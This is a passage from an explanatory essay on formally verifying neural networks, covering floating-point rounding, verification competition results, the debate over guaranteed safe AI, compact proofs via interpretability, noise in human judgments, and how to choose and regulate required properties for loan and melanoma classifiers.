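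With 16-bit numbers, neither tool certified anything. At that precision, each operation can have a relative error of 1 in 2,048, and a neuron that adds 3,072 pixel values could accumulate an error larger than the sum. Many large models run with 16 bits or fewer. Their hardware often adds the products in 32 bits, which should reduce the errors, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

Murray says that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and Marabou all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Their proofs therefore apply to a network slightly different from the one that runs.

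Rounding also makes verification competitions harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted input range, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly. A tool got full points if its counterexample brought the network's output within 0.0001 of breaking the property, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

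### Wrong verdicts and proofs that others can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but accepting a claim that none exists usually requires trusting the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was marked wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties reduced its score to zero on two sets of problems. If they had counted as timeouts, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

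The organisers can penalise a false proof only if they know the right answer or some tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include problems with known answers, built from logic puzzles, and others with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from a problem with a hidden counterexample.

Wrong proofs could go undetected on the vision transformer queries. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Yet ACT came tenth overall, had ten penalties on other sets, and proved only 35 CIFAR-100 queries where α,β-CROWN proved 127. It may have an unusually good method for transformers, or some of the proofs may be wrong. The competition results don't show which, because the proposers had removed most images with a known counterexample.

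A verifier can settle such doubts by producing a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. For the two-ReLU network, the proof would record the split on the difference neuron and, for each half, the short calculation that gives m ≥ 0.5. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole perturbation set and that each inequality follows. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split, and it can use exact fractions. A hard query may need millions of cases, so the proof file can be very large. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

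Checkable proofs become more valuable as AI writes more of the tools. Murray used AI throughout his research, including to develop the proofs of his theorems. The proof assistant Rocq checked every step of those proofs, but he still had to confirm that the definitions and theorems meant what he intended. The certifier that produced his results is separate Python code, also written with AI, and it has been tested but not proved correct.

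### Inputs that nobody checked

A certified accuracy of 66.04% is a statistic based on proofs about individual test images. Each proof, or certificate, shows that the model's classification stays the same for every image within 2/255 of one test image. The percentage applies to new images only if they resemble the test collection. The certificates will almost certainly not cover a photograph that a car takes tomorrow, because it would have to lie within 2/255 of a test image.

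One remedy is to run the verifier while the system is in use. Murray's check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, so a car could apply it to every frame and slow down whenever a frame fails. A verifier that may need 1,000 seconds can't be used this way. Even when a frame passes, the certificate shows only that small changes wouldn't alter the decision, which may still be wrong.

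Dolcetti and colleagues also criticise the habit of verifying models instead of whole systems. A network may receive its input from a dirty camera or a faulty data-processing step, and other software may misinterpret its output. They argue that a system is safe only if every component and interaction is safe. This is too strict for a system with backups, where a radar might detect what the camera misses, but someone then has to verify that the backup works.

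A few problems in the competition do include the surroundings. In the cersyve set, one network combines a controller, a model of how the controlled machine moves, and a function that marks states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the machine always moves from a marked state to another marked state. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The tasks have only two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

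Such a proof depends on the model of the machine. Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v, and the model assumes it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The modelled car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second, a proof could show that every distance above 40 metres is safe. On a wet road, the real car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 67 metres. It could then hit the wall from a distance that the proof correctly showed to be safe for the modelled car.

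### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm according to the world model.

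Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. He said that there is no complete set of rules for modeling biology and human society, where the most serious threats would arise, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

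Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters point out that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, which can include uncertainty. In the braking example, an engineer who knows only that the brakes give a deceleration between 3 and 8 metres per second squared can require a stopping distance of 67 metres. The proof then covers wet roads, and the engineer doesn't have to predict the weather.

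This reply works where people can agree on a cautious range, as they often can for brakes, power grids or aircraft. It is much weaker for a general assistant that answers questions and writes software for millions of people. Nobody has a comparable range for how a reader will use advice, and a range wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful answer. The dispute is therefore mostly about which tasks have a trustworthy world model. Vibecheck and Murray's theorems suggest that AI can already reduce the work of writing verifiers and proofs, but they are not evidence that it can provide such a model.

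### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Even with a good specification, a proof about a large network may be too long to produce. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

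The most direct proof runs the network on every list. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. A shorter proof uses the mechanism. In simplified form, the network gives larger numbers more attention and then copies the number that receives the most. A program can compare the attention scores of all 2,016 pairs of different numbers. If the largest number always scores at least 3 higher than the others, its share of the attention is at least:

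1 / (1 + 3e^(−3)) ≈ 87%

The program then checks that 87% is enough for the network to copy the right number, whatever the other 13% contributes. If the gap in scores is only 0.5, as it might be for neighbouring numbers such as 41 and 42, the guaranteed share falls to 35%. The proof may fail for lists with such a small gap even though the network answers them correctly, which lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee.

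Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter limits on accuracy. This offers a way to test an explanation without relying on whether people find it convincing.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that no explanation covers. Trained weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a short proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In practice they largely cancel out, but showing this would mean examining them one by one, making the proof long again. The networks in these experiments had a single attention layer. In a network with dozens of layers, the allowances for irregularities could exceed the margin long before the calculation reaches the output.

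## Choosing which properties of human decisions to require

People have to decide whether a property is worth requiring, because a verifier can only establish whether a model has it. The usual argument for requiring a property is that competent people's decisions have it, so a model's should too. An objection is that people often give different answers to the same case, contradict their earlier decisions and respond to details that should make no difference.

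### How inconsistent people are

Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent 50 US federal judges the same files on convicted defendants and asked for sentences. Twenty of the files came from real cases chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work. In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The disagreement went beyond a few extreme judges, since 12 of the 45 sentences in that case were for 15 years or more and another 12 were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

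Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, measured where such differences come from. They analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges gave in 16 invented cases, each described by seven facts. The facts of the case explained 45% of the variation in prison terms, and the general severity of the judge explained 21%. The other 34% came from interactions, mostly because judges gave different weight to the same facts. For example, some judges took robbery much more seriously than fraud, while others saw less difference. Clancy and colleagues warn that invented cases give only a rough indication of the disagreement in real courts.

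Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgments noise. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of their book, cites a study in which the average prison sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. According to a review by Econlib, the book attributes most noise to interactions between judge and case. This kind of noise is hard to correct. A court could adjust for a judge who always adds two years, but Partridge and Eldridge found that almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others.

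Insurance companies have the same problem. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that in one company the median difference between the prices two underwriters set for the same policy was 55%, and for claims adjusters' payouts it was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. The measure divides the difference between two figures by their average, as Collins explains in *Noise*, a blog post on Kahneman's earlier work. A difference of 55% could therefore mean premiums of £725 and £1,275.

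Experts also sometimes change their decisions when they see the same case again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier, without saying that the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most changed decisions became "inconclusive", and much of the variation came from borderline pairs.

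Pathologists who diagnose skin biopsies are less consistent. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* describes a study in which each pathologist read the same 48 slides twice, at least eight months apart. According to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, the 187 participants agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 67% of the time and with one another 55%.

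Irrelevant circumstances can change decisions too. Asylum judges were 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an application if they had granted the previous one, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* In a 1981 experiment on the effect of wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22% preferred the certain option when the same options were described in terms of deaths.

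Preferences can reverse depending on how people are asked about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected.

Some of this inconsistency disappears when one model replaces many people. A bank that uses a single fixed network instead of 50 loan officers gets the same answer every time it submits the same file. Collins reports that Kahneman and his co-authors recommend algorithms mainly for this reason. But such a network can still give different answers for two nearly identical files, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

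### What people do, what they endorse and what the task demands

Human inconsistency undermines a requirement only if the requirement is meant to describe what people do. It could instead express what people endorse on reflection, or what a model needs to do its job. In *Noise*, an article on inconsistent professionals, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) point out that organisations expect identical cases to receive similar treatment. An organisation can expect this even if its staff often fall short.

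The three standards lead to different answers for a bank predicting which applicants will repay a loan. The entries below are plausible answers, not survey results.

| Possible rule | What loan officers do | What they endorse | What predicting repayment demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical applications get the same decision | Sometimes break it | Yes | Yes |
| The previous applicant's result has no influence | Sometimes break it | Yes | Yes |
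| Nearly equal applications get the same decision | Usually follow it | Yes, at first | No, because a cut-off has to fall somewhere |
| The applicant's postcode has no influence | Vary | Many would | No, if postcode helps to predict repayment |

Human behavior is a poor standard for lending models. If loan officers make the same decision only 90% of the time when they see the same application again, a model held to that standard could change its answer on one in ten repeated applications. The standard works better where human perception defines the right answer. For example, Hu and colleagues could measure how much frost people tolerate in a photograph of a car because the question was whether people could still see the car.

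To find out what officers endorse, the bank can show them two conflicting decisions on the same file and ask whether both should stand. If an officer gives a good reason for the difference, such as a change in interest rates between the two dates, then the cases weren't identical, and the rule needs the date or the interest rate as another input. If nobody can give a reason, that supports keeping the rule.

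People can endorse rules that conflict. A loan officer may want to ignore postcodes and keep defaults as low as possible, and the bank then has to choose between them. The task's requirements are easier to measure, but they depend on how the bank defines the task. If the task is only to predict repayment, the model may use any feature that helps. Requiring it not to disadvantage people for where they live restricts which features it may use.

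### Why these properties are not enough

A model that refuses every loan application is perfectly invariant, because no change to an application alters the decision. It treats similar applicants alike, ignores every protected attribute, and never gives a stronger applicant a worse result than a weaker one, but it never lends any money. A scan classifier that reports "healthy" for every patient passes the same checks and misses every illness.

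All of these properties limit how far two outputs can differ, so a model that always gives the same output satisfies them. Merging a model's output categories can't break them either. Suppose a model sorts applicants into "approve", "review" and "refuse", and always gives similar applicants the same result. If the bank merges "review" with "refuse", similar applicants still get the same result, even though the model now distinguishes fewer cases.

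A constant model can also meet an accuracy requirement. If 95% of applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone is 95% accurate. The bank should therefore measure separately the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves and the share of the others that it refuses. Requiring at least 80% on the first measure and 60% on the second excludes both constant models, because refusing everyone scores 0% on the first and approving everyone scores 0% on the second.

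A specification can also demand different answers directly:

for all x in G: class(x) = approve

for all x in D: class(x) = refuse

G might contain applicants with no missed payments and very little debt, and D might contain applicants with several recent defaults and debts far above their income. A model that makes the same decision for every applicant must fail one of the two rules. These rules complement the rules against obvious errors in ACAS Xu, because they require the model to respond to information that matters.

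ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, makes a similar distinction. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. (A note to the definition says that a more sensitive network is less likely to respond to informative changes, which must be a slip for "more likely".)

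### When desirable properties conflict

A fairness rule can forbid a feature that improves predictions. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups and can't otherwise tell them apart. In group A 96% would repay, and in group B 84% would. The bank earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £900 on each default:

- Lending to group A: 480 × £100 − 20 × £900 = £30,000
- Lending to group B: 420 × £100 − 80 × £900 = −£30,000

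If the bank can use group membership, it lends only to group A and makes £30,000. If it has to treat the groups alike, it makes nothing, whether it lends to everyone or to nobody. But using group membership means refusing 420 people who would have repaid, solely because of their group. A verifier can check either policy, but it can't be used to choose between them. Better information might remove the conflict, for example if existing debts identify the likely defaulters in both groups.

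Fairness rules can also conflict with each other. Dolcetti and colleagues mention a possible trade-off between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B have credit scores above the cut-off. To approve half of each group, the bank must refuse some members of group A above the cut-off and approve some members of group B below it. Two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group.

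Invariance can also conflict with sensitivity, as happened with the handwritten digits that people relabelled.

A model that copies people's consistency can also copy their bias. Suppose loan officers deduct an average of 5 points from applicants who live in one district, and their scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10. An applicant who deserves a score 3 points above the cut-off would then score 2 points below it on average. Because of the random variation, about 42% of officers would still approve the loan. A model that learns the average score removes the variation and keeps the deduction, so it refuses this applicant every time.

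The model is more accurate by the usual measure, mean squared error. This is the bias squared plus the variance, so it falls from 25 + 100 = 125 to 25. The model would also pass a test of whether it treats similar residents of the district alike. The bank would have to compare residents with otherwise identical applicants from elsewhere to discover the problem. Dolcetti and colleagues add that few verification methods can prove anything about training data, although biased data is a likely source of biased models.

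### Criteria for choosing

Five questions can help a developer decide whether to require a property:

- How much harm results if the property fails?
- Do people agree that it should hold?
- Can the developer state it without relying on a disputed measure?
- Can anyone check it on a model of this size?
- How much accuracy does it cost?

The answers differ between a classifier that diagnoses skin cancer from images of biopsy slides and a model that approves loans.

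For the slide classifier, *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) shows where experts agree. Eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience independently diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They were unanimous on 30 of 37 invasive melanomas more than 4 millimetres thick, but on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas.

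Missing a thick melanoma is dangerous and widely recognised as an error, so a rule against it scores well on harm and agreement. But nobody can describe every such melanoma in terms of pixels, so the developer has to test the classifier on slides with an undisputed diagnosis. The 30 unanimous cases are too few to verify a strict limit on the miss rate, because even if the classifier detected all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate would be almost 10%.

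Invariance is also a reasonable requirement for a model that diagnoses disease from slide images. Turning a slide or scanning it slightly brighter doesn't change the disease, so the diagnosis should stay the same. Slide images are usually far too large for exact verification, but the developer can test many angles and scanner settings, or use a statistical certificate for changes such as brightness.

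A rule that similar lesions must get the same diagnosis is much harder to justify, because there is no agreed measure of similarity and experts disagree on many of the cases it would affect. The labels for those cases are also weak, because when fewer than five pathologists agreed, the most experienced one decided, and that pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others. It would be better to require the classifier to refer disputed cases to people.

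A second reader may help with those cases. At one hospital, where two people always check a melanoma diagnosis, the original diagnosis matched the panel's in 94.3% of cases. At the other hospitals with enough cases to compare, the figure was between 80.7% and 82.5%. The first hospital also used extra imaging and laboratory tests, so the second reader may not explain the whole difference.

A loan model has a few inputs with clear meanings, which makes other properties practical. Most people would agree that an extra missed payment shouldn't improve an applicant's chances. This monotonicity rule needs no measure of distance, and a verifier can prove it for a small network. A rule about a protected attribute is just as easy to state, and the harm from breaking it can be serious. The accuracy lost by enforcing it varies between datasets, as Zhang and Sun showed.

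Collins describes an even simpler loan model, which Kahneman and his co-authors call a reasoned rule. The bank chooses six to eight relevant variables, such as income and debts. It converts each into a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and reverses the sign for variables that count against the applicant. It then bases its decision on the average of these scores.

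With six variables, raising income by one standard deviation always adds 1/6 to the score, and raising debts by the same amount subtracts 1/6. It is easy to check from the formula that the model is monotone and that small changes in the variables have small effects on the score. A bank could use this model as a baseline. If a neural network predicts repayment only slightly better, the bank may have little reason to accept a model that is harder to check.

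| Property | Slide classifier | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after small changes | Require for rotation, brightness and focus; test or certify | Limit the change in the score, because decisions must change at the cut-off |
| Similar cases treated alike | Refer disputed cases to people instead | Require when only a protected attribute differs; prove |
| Stronger case never does worse | No suitable input | Require for income, debts and missed payments; prove |
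| No obvious errors | Require for thick melanomas; test | Require for very strong and very weak applicants; prove |

### What standards and laws demand

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how developers can use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. They must use clear attributes to define the domain, the set of inputs the network is meant to handle. To prove that the network still performs well on noisy inputs, they must also state a stability property. In one of the standard's examples, a classifier should still recognise a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Developers can check whether the output stays within a given limit or measure how large the stable region is.

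The standard recommends stability properties only where the expected behaviour is regular. This advice suits the slide classifier, because rotating a slide should never change the diagnosis, but a tiny difference in the tissue might. The standard is voluntary and mainly describes a method, so readers learn little from a developer's claim to have followed it unless the developer also reports the domain, the property and the result.

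Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" here refers to steady performance over time, not to treating similar people alike. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, protect it against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a value for ε or a minimum certified accuracy, and it doesn't require a formal proof.

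These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act placed medical devices in the second category.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards, and their slow progress was a main reason for the postponement. Their committee on AI also worked with ISO/IEC on 24029-2, but a standard has this legal effect only once the EU has published it in the Journal.

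Aviation has gone further in naming properties. In 2023, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint study that applies formal methods to a network estimating a bearing's remaining life. The properties include stability under small changes in sensor readings and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater damage don't lead to a longer estimate. ForMuLA is a research study and imposes no duties. In its separate guidance on machine learning, EASA expects applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust in its intended operating conditions, and it treats formal methods as one possible way to do so.

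Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators to require guarantees before companies can sell machine-learning systems, as they do for other safety-critical software. Such a rule would need to name the properties. If it demanded only some proof of robustness, a company could satisfy it with a tiny ε or a model that hardly responds to its inputs.

### Where models outperform people

Requiring a model to agree with people can limit how much more accurate than them it becomes. Suppose pathologists are right in 90% of cases, and a rule requires the model to match their diagnosis in 95%. A model that could otherwise reach 99% accuracy can then reach at most 95%, because it can correct the pathologists in no more than 5% of cases.

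Human labels can also hide a model's advantage. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 14.9% of cases. A model that always matched the panel would appear wrong in those cases if a developer tested it against the local diagnoses. The panel could be wrong too, so the patients' later health would be better evidence where it is available.

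Human perception is a poor guide to invariance when a model can use information that people can't see. Suppose an early tumour changes some pixels in a scan by 5/255, too little for a radiologist to notice. A rule that forbids the diagnosis from changing when pixels change by up to 8/255 would force the model to give the scan the same label with and without the tumour. The developer should instead base the perturbation set on changes that the scanner produces, such as measured electronic noise. If that noise can look exactly like the tumour, no model can reliably distinguish the two using a single scan.

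A model that does better than people on average can still make absurd mistakes, as the ImageNet classifiers did, so some human standards are worth keeping. Rules against such mistakes remain useful because they rely on cases where almost everyone agrees. The consistency checks for chess programs and forecasters also remain valid, because they don't depend on how well people perform.

A developer also needs good evidence that the model outperforms people. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Past repayments can therefore show whether a new model is right to refuse people whom loan officers approved, but not whether it is right to approve people whom officers refused. The bank can test those approvals by lending to a small random sample of these applicants and accepting that some will default.
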